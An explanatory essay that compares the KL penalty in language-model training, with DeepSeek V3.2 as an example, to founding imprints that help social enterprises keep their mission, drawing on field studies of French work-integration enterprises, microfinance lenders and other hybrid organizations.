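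For V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and search, then used their responses to train a single model. A final stage of reinforcement learning mixed reasoning, tool-using tasks and human preferences. DeepSeek credits this mixture with balancing performance across domains and avoiding the forgetting that often occurs when developers train a model on one domain after another. This explanation is plausible because the model is rewarded in every domain until training ends, so it doesn't rely on the penalty alone to preserve its skills.

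For the reasoning and tool-using tasks, DeepSeek rewarded correct results and consistent language and penalized length. It says the length penalty limited V3.2's performance. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, only on reasoning and with a weaker length penalty. This version did better on reasoning tests by writing longer responses. DeepSeek thus adjusted the trade-off between accuracy and brevity through the length penalty and the choice of training tasks.

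## Field studies of organizations with two missions

A social enterprise pursues a social mission and sells goods or services to pay for it, so it too must balance more than one goal. Sociologists have warned for decades that such organizations can lose sight of the mission while trying to survive and become efficient. One explanation for why some keep both goals is that their founding left an imprint. Field studies have examined the drawbacks of an imprint, who maintains it and how it changes, and their findings can be used to check the comparison with the KL penalty.

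### What counts as an imprint

The term comes from research on young birds such as chicks and ducklings, which form social attachments during a brief period early in life. According to *Imprinting and Attachment*, maturation helps to start this sensitive period but a specific kind of experience ends it, and the evidence doesn't support researchers' earlier view that the period starts and ends by itself.

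De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020), in *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, trace the idea of organizational imprinting to the sociologists Philip Selznick and Arthur Stinchcombe. Stinchcombe's 1965 work is the usual starting point for the claim that the context in which an organization begins has a lasting effect on it. Lee and Battilana (2013), in *How the Zebra Got Its Stripes*, apply the idea to individuals. Drawing on a review by Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik, they define imprinting as the persistent effects of a person's surroundings during sensitive periods on their later behaviour.

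Persistence is the hardest part of this definition to check. If a lender still serves poor households because its current donors insist on it, their demands are enough to explain its behaviour without an imprint. Researchers can detect an imprint only where present conditions favour different behaviour.

Lee and Battilana cite a study by Higgins of people who began their careers as junior managers at Baxter, a fast-growing pharmaceutical company that gave young employees a lot of autonomy. When they later founded their own companies, they managed and coached employees the same way. Baxter's rules no longer applied to them, so they must have brought the habit with them.

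### What a social imprint costs

The most direct evidence on whether a founding emphasis protects a mission comes from French work integration social enterprises. These organizations hire long-term unemployed people, train them, and sell what they produce. They aim to move the workers into ordinary jobs.

Battilana, Sengul and colleagues (2015), in *Harnessing Productive Tensions in Hybrid Organizations*, analysed panel data that tracked the same enterprises from 2003 to 2007. They define social imprinting as the founding team's early emphasis on accomplishing the social mission. Their results fit the prediction that a stronger social imprint directly improves social performance. But a stronger imprint also goes with lower economic productivity, which indirectly harms social performance because higher productivity improves it.

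Whether the imprint helps overall depends on the sizes of these effects. In an invented example, a stronger imprint directly adds 5 points to social performance but lowers productivity by 4 points. If each point of productivity is worth half a point of social performance, the indirect loss is 2 points and social performance rises by 3 overall. If each point is worth 1.5 points, the indirect loss is 6 and social performance falls by 1 overall. The effects have the same signs in both cases, so the signs alone don't show that founders should emphasize the mission as strongly as possible.

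*Combining social welfare and market logics* (Battilana, Pache and colleagues, 2012), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, gives the imprint a different role. It reports that investment in the social mission is associated with better social performance, and that a social imprint and productivity both increase the benefit of that investment. Part of an imprint's value may therefore depend on how much the enterprise later spends on its social mission. The paper also covers French enterprises from 2003 to 2007, so the two results do not independently confirm each other.

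A dispute over workers' time suggests one way an imprint could lower productivity. Battilana (2018), in *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals*, describes how enterprises must divide that time between the production line and sessions with social workers. Time on the line earns revenue and gives workers technical experience, while the sessions help them with health, housing, job applications and social skills. Workers need both to find and keep a job, but more time for one leaves less for the other. In some enterprises, social workers and commercial staff disagreed so strongly that they risked paralysing the organization. A founding team that put the mission first might well have left a habit of favouring the sessions.

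The 2015 study also compared individual enterprises to see how those with a strong social imprint could limit the damage to productivity. One effective arrangement gave social and economic work to separate groups. Social workers handled support and training, production supervisors handled output and quality, and the two groups met in what the researchers call "spaces of negotiation" to discuss particular trade-offs until they agreed. These comparisons are good evidence of how the arrangement works, but weaker evidence of how often it would succeed elsewhere.

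Other organizations have kept both goals without dividing the work. Los Andes, a Bolivian lender to small entrepreneurs, made the same employees responsible for social and commercial results. It also hired graduates with almost no work experience, hoping to avoid the conflicts that had arisen between former bankers and former social workers in Bolivian microfinance. Combining the work was easier there because each loan both earned interest and served the mission. A work integration enterprise sells to one group and helps another, so some of its social and commercial tasks have to be separate.

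### How founders' careers carry over

Founders' past experiences can leave imprints that affect what kind of organization they create. Lee and Battilana compare two ventures that address poor eyesight in developing countries. The Centre for Vision in the Developing World uses donations to distribute adjustable glasses. VisionSpring has local entrepreneurs sell glasses in their own communities, which gives them an income and helps cover the costs. Both have a social mission, but only VisionSpring is a hybrid, because it also earns money from sales.

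Lee and Battilana (2013) used archives and surveys to study more than 700 founders of new social ventures. Founders were more likely to create a hybrid if they or their parents had worked in business, or if they had a professional education. *How the Zebra Got its Stripes* (2020), a later version of the study, covers over 2,000 new ventures and again finds that both the founder's and the parents' commercial experience matter.

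The early years in business mattered most. The researchers had predicted this because they expected long careers to make commercial habits automatic, making it harder for founders to see how those habits could serve a social purpose. The 2020 study found that each further year of experience added less than the one before. This is a weaker claim than that a long business career makes a hybrid less likely.

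It is also unclear whether business experience is enough by itself. In her 2018 essay, Battilana writes that the research links hybrids to founders who had worked in both the business and social sectors. If the combination matters most, these founders may have learned to reconcile two ways of working instead of just bringing one with them.

The ventures were new, so the study shows what founders put into an organization but not how long it lasts. The closest parallel in language models is how training text tilts the reference model toward one objective before any KL penalty applies.

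The founder's present surroundings also matter. Battilana reports related research on applicants to a global fellowship for new social ventures. Women were less likely than men to create hybrids, but the difference was smaller in communities where more women owned businesses. Some of what looks like an imprint from an earlier career could therefore reflect the community where the founder lives now.

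### After the founders leave

De Cuyper and colleagues observed a social venture whose entrepreneurs left soon after founding it. The original imprint persisted because the remaining members reinforced it from below. New leaders and outside conditions then altered it through processes the researchers call imprint reforming and imprint coupling. The result was a "sedimented imprint", in which the early layer remained but its function and how it appeared had changed.

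This single case can't show how often an imprint outlasts the founders, but it does show that asking whether an imprint survived may be too simple. An enterprise could keep its founders' language about helping people while using it to justify quite different decisions, and a researcher who looked only at the language would find no change.

In *Institutional Imprinting as a Source of Managerial Attention Priority*, Zhang and Gong (2025) looked for an imprint of founding ownership in Chinese mixed-ownership enterprises, which have both state and private owners. Firms that began under state ownership pursued financial and social goals at the same time, while those that began under private ownership pursued them one after the other. Whether this difference persisted or decayed depended on the power of coalitions, groups inside and outside the firm that can influence its goals.

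An imprint would produce this pattern, but so could present ownership. If firms that began under state ownership still have more powerful state shareholders, those shareholders could be demanding social results now. This possibility is hard to dismiss because the pattern depends on coalition power. That dependence also suggests that a founding emphasis lasts partly because someone with influence still wants it.

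The result also makes balance harder to measure. Suppose a firm concentrates on profit for two years and on its social goals for the next two. Over the four years it has served both, but in any single year it looks lopsided, so a researcher who visited in the second year might report that the firm had abandoned its social goals.

### When a change counts as mission drift

In *Anchors Aweigh*, Grimes, Williams and Zhao define mission drift as a discontinuity that outsiders perceive between an organization's actions and its image, which is what those outsiders see as central and distinctive about it. By this definition, drift depends on the audience as well as the organization's conduct, and it isn't automatically a failure.

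The best-known accusations of mission drift concern microfinance. In 2011 Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work in the field, wrote that several lenders had drifted from serving the poor toward making profits. Researchers have often treated growing loan sizes as a sign of drift, because wealthier clients take larger loans. But a poor client whose business succeeds may also need a larger loan, and that growth would be evidence that the mission was working.

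Grimes and colleagues argue that audiences judge an organization on its authenticity (how well its actions match its identity) and its responsiveness (how well they match its environment). A change can make an organization look less authentic but more responsive. An organization that never changed would look perfectly authentic but might still fail the people it was founded to help. Authenticity corresponds roughly to the KL penalty, and responsiveness to the reward.

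When more borrowers defaulted than expected, Avante, a Brazilian microfinance lender, had to choose between raising interest rates to protect its finances and keeping them unchanged to protect its clients. According to Battilana, the managers kept rates unchanged and accepted lower profits, expecting new mobile technology to restore profitability, which it did. Had the technology failed, keeping rates unchanged could have put the lender, and therefore its mission, at risk.

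Organizations can also respond to accusations of drift by revising their mission. As criticism of its effects on society grew, Facebook replaced its stated purpose of making the world more open and connected with one about building community and bringing the world closer together. Grimes and colleagues call such efforts "mission work", which can involve changes in conduct as well as in presentation. They think drift can benefit an organization that does this work skilfully. Their article explains how drift could be a form of adaptation, but it offers a theory with illustrative examples, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

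### Why the effect of an imprint is hard to isolate

Researchers have to compare organizations that already differ, because they can't found the same enterprise twice with a different emphasis. Developers can do the equivalent with a model by training it at two values of β. The field studies also usually include only organizations that still exist.

A study that leaves out failed enterprises can underestimate how much an imprint lowers productivity. Suppose weakly imprinted enterprises have an average productivity of 100. Among 100 strongly imprinted ones, half have a productivity of 100 and half have 60, for an average of 80. If 30 of the less productive ones close before researchers collect their data, the remaining 70 average about 89. The measured difference falls from 20 points to 11, although the imprint's effect on each enterprise hasn't changed.

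Case studies have a similar weakness when researchers choose organizations that succeeded. Battilana observes that, among the organizations she has studied, those that kept both goals over time shared a culture committed to both. This is useful for describing successful organizations, but to show that the culture caused their success, researchers would also need to know how many failed organizations had it.

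Another difficulty is that founders who care most about the social mission may choose to hire the people least ready for work. Productivity would then be lower because of whom the enterprise employs, even if the founders' early emphasis had no lasting influence on how it operates. An enterprise's founding emphasis never changes, so following the enterprise for several years can't by itself separate the effect of that emphasis from the effects of its other permanent characteristics.

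Finally, people often identify an imprint after its supposed effects have appeared. A manager of a successful social enterprise may remember the founders as more devoted to the mission than they seemed at the time. Researchers may also call a founding value an imprint only if it lasted, which would make imprints persistent by definition. Lee and Battilana's measures are less exposed to these problems because a founder's previous jobs and parents' occupations are facts that predate the venture.

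### The comparison, feature by feature

An imprint and a KL penalty both give an earlier state some influence over later behaviour, but they differ in almost every detail of how they do it.

| Feature | KL penalty | Organizational imprint |
|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | An exact copy of an earlier model | A founding value or practice, whose function can change |
| What enforces it | An explicit charge during training | People, routines, rules, hiring and promotion |
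| What it costs | Some of the available reward | Productivity, in the French enterprises |
| How it changes | Developers change β or the reference model | Leaders, members and outside conditions reshape it |
| Effect of a lopsided start | The lean persists unless reward outweighs it | The lean may persist, or outsiders may press against it |

The greatest difference is that an imprint may attach to the mission in particular, while a KL penalty penalizes a change of vocabulary on the same terms as a change in which goals the model serves. A work integration enterprise can change its products, premises and accounting software and still be just as committed to finding people jobs. The penalty that Dierking and colleagues proposed on the mix of perspectives is closer to a mission-specific imprint, because it leaves the rest of the model's behaviour free to change. But imprints aren't always so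 selective, since the French founders' emphasis on the mission seems to have affected productivity too.

The KL penalty applies without anyone's agreement and stops when training ends, whereas an imprint has to work through people while the organization is operating. Battilana describes a natural foods cooperative that wrote both its moral and practical aims into its mission, bylaws and policies when it was founded. Member committees kept revising the bylaws by consensus, so the aims stayed under discussion. A natural foods retailer preferred to promote managers who valued both goals. Such arrangements can fail if members lose interest, but they let people notice when a rule no longer serves its purpose.

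A bylaw can also forbid something outright, whereas the KL penalty puts a price on it that a large enough reward can outweigh.

Some organizations protect a mission by means other than imprinting. Digital Divide Data, a Cambodian social enterprise, set separate social and business goals. In 2005, for example, it planned to train 400 young leaders in technology skills within three years and to cover its business costs from client revenue. It tracked how many disadvantaged people it hired and how many staff moved on to other jobs, and it appointed a full-time director for the social mission. When the board saw from the figures that the enterprise had missed its social goals, it gave them more attention. This is much closer to training with minimum scores, where an objective gains weight while its score is below the minimum, than to a KL penalty for departing from a reference model.

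In the French enterprises, lower productivity harmed the social mission that the anchor was supposed to protect. With a KL penalty, a strong anchor limits how much a model can improve, but a weighted sum scores each objective separately, so a shortfall in one doesn't automatically lower another's score. The shortfall can still make the result less useful to users. If an anchor to a brief reference model keeps a model brief but also keeps its answers wrong, the model is of little use.

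Developers renew the penalty by replacing the reference model, as DeepSeek does periodically. But the venture that De Cuyper and colleagues observed kept the old layer when it added the new one. Penalizing divergence from both the original model and a newer one would imitate this better. The Chinese firms suggest another parallel, because a powerful coalition can weaken an imprint much as a large reward gap can outweigh an unchanged β.

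The two cases differ most clearly when the starting point is lopsided. If the reference model splits 90/10 and rewards are equal, the optimal policy keeps the 90/10 split. An organization's origin can have the opposite effect. Pache and Santos studied hybrids in a field where social goals predominated. Those from the social sector already had outsiders' trust and could borrow freely from both social and commercial practices. Those from the commercial sector aroused suspicion and had to prove themselves, so they moved away from their origin and adopted mostly social practices. A KL penalty has no mechanism that reacts to a reference model's lean in this way.
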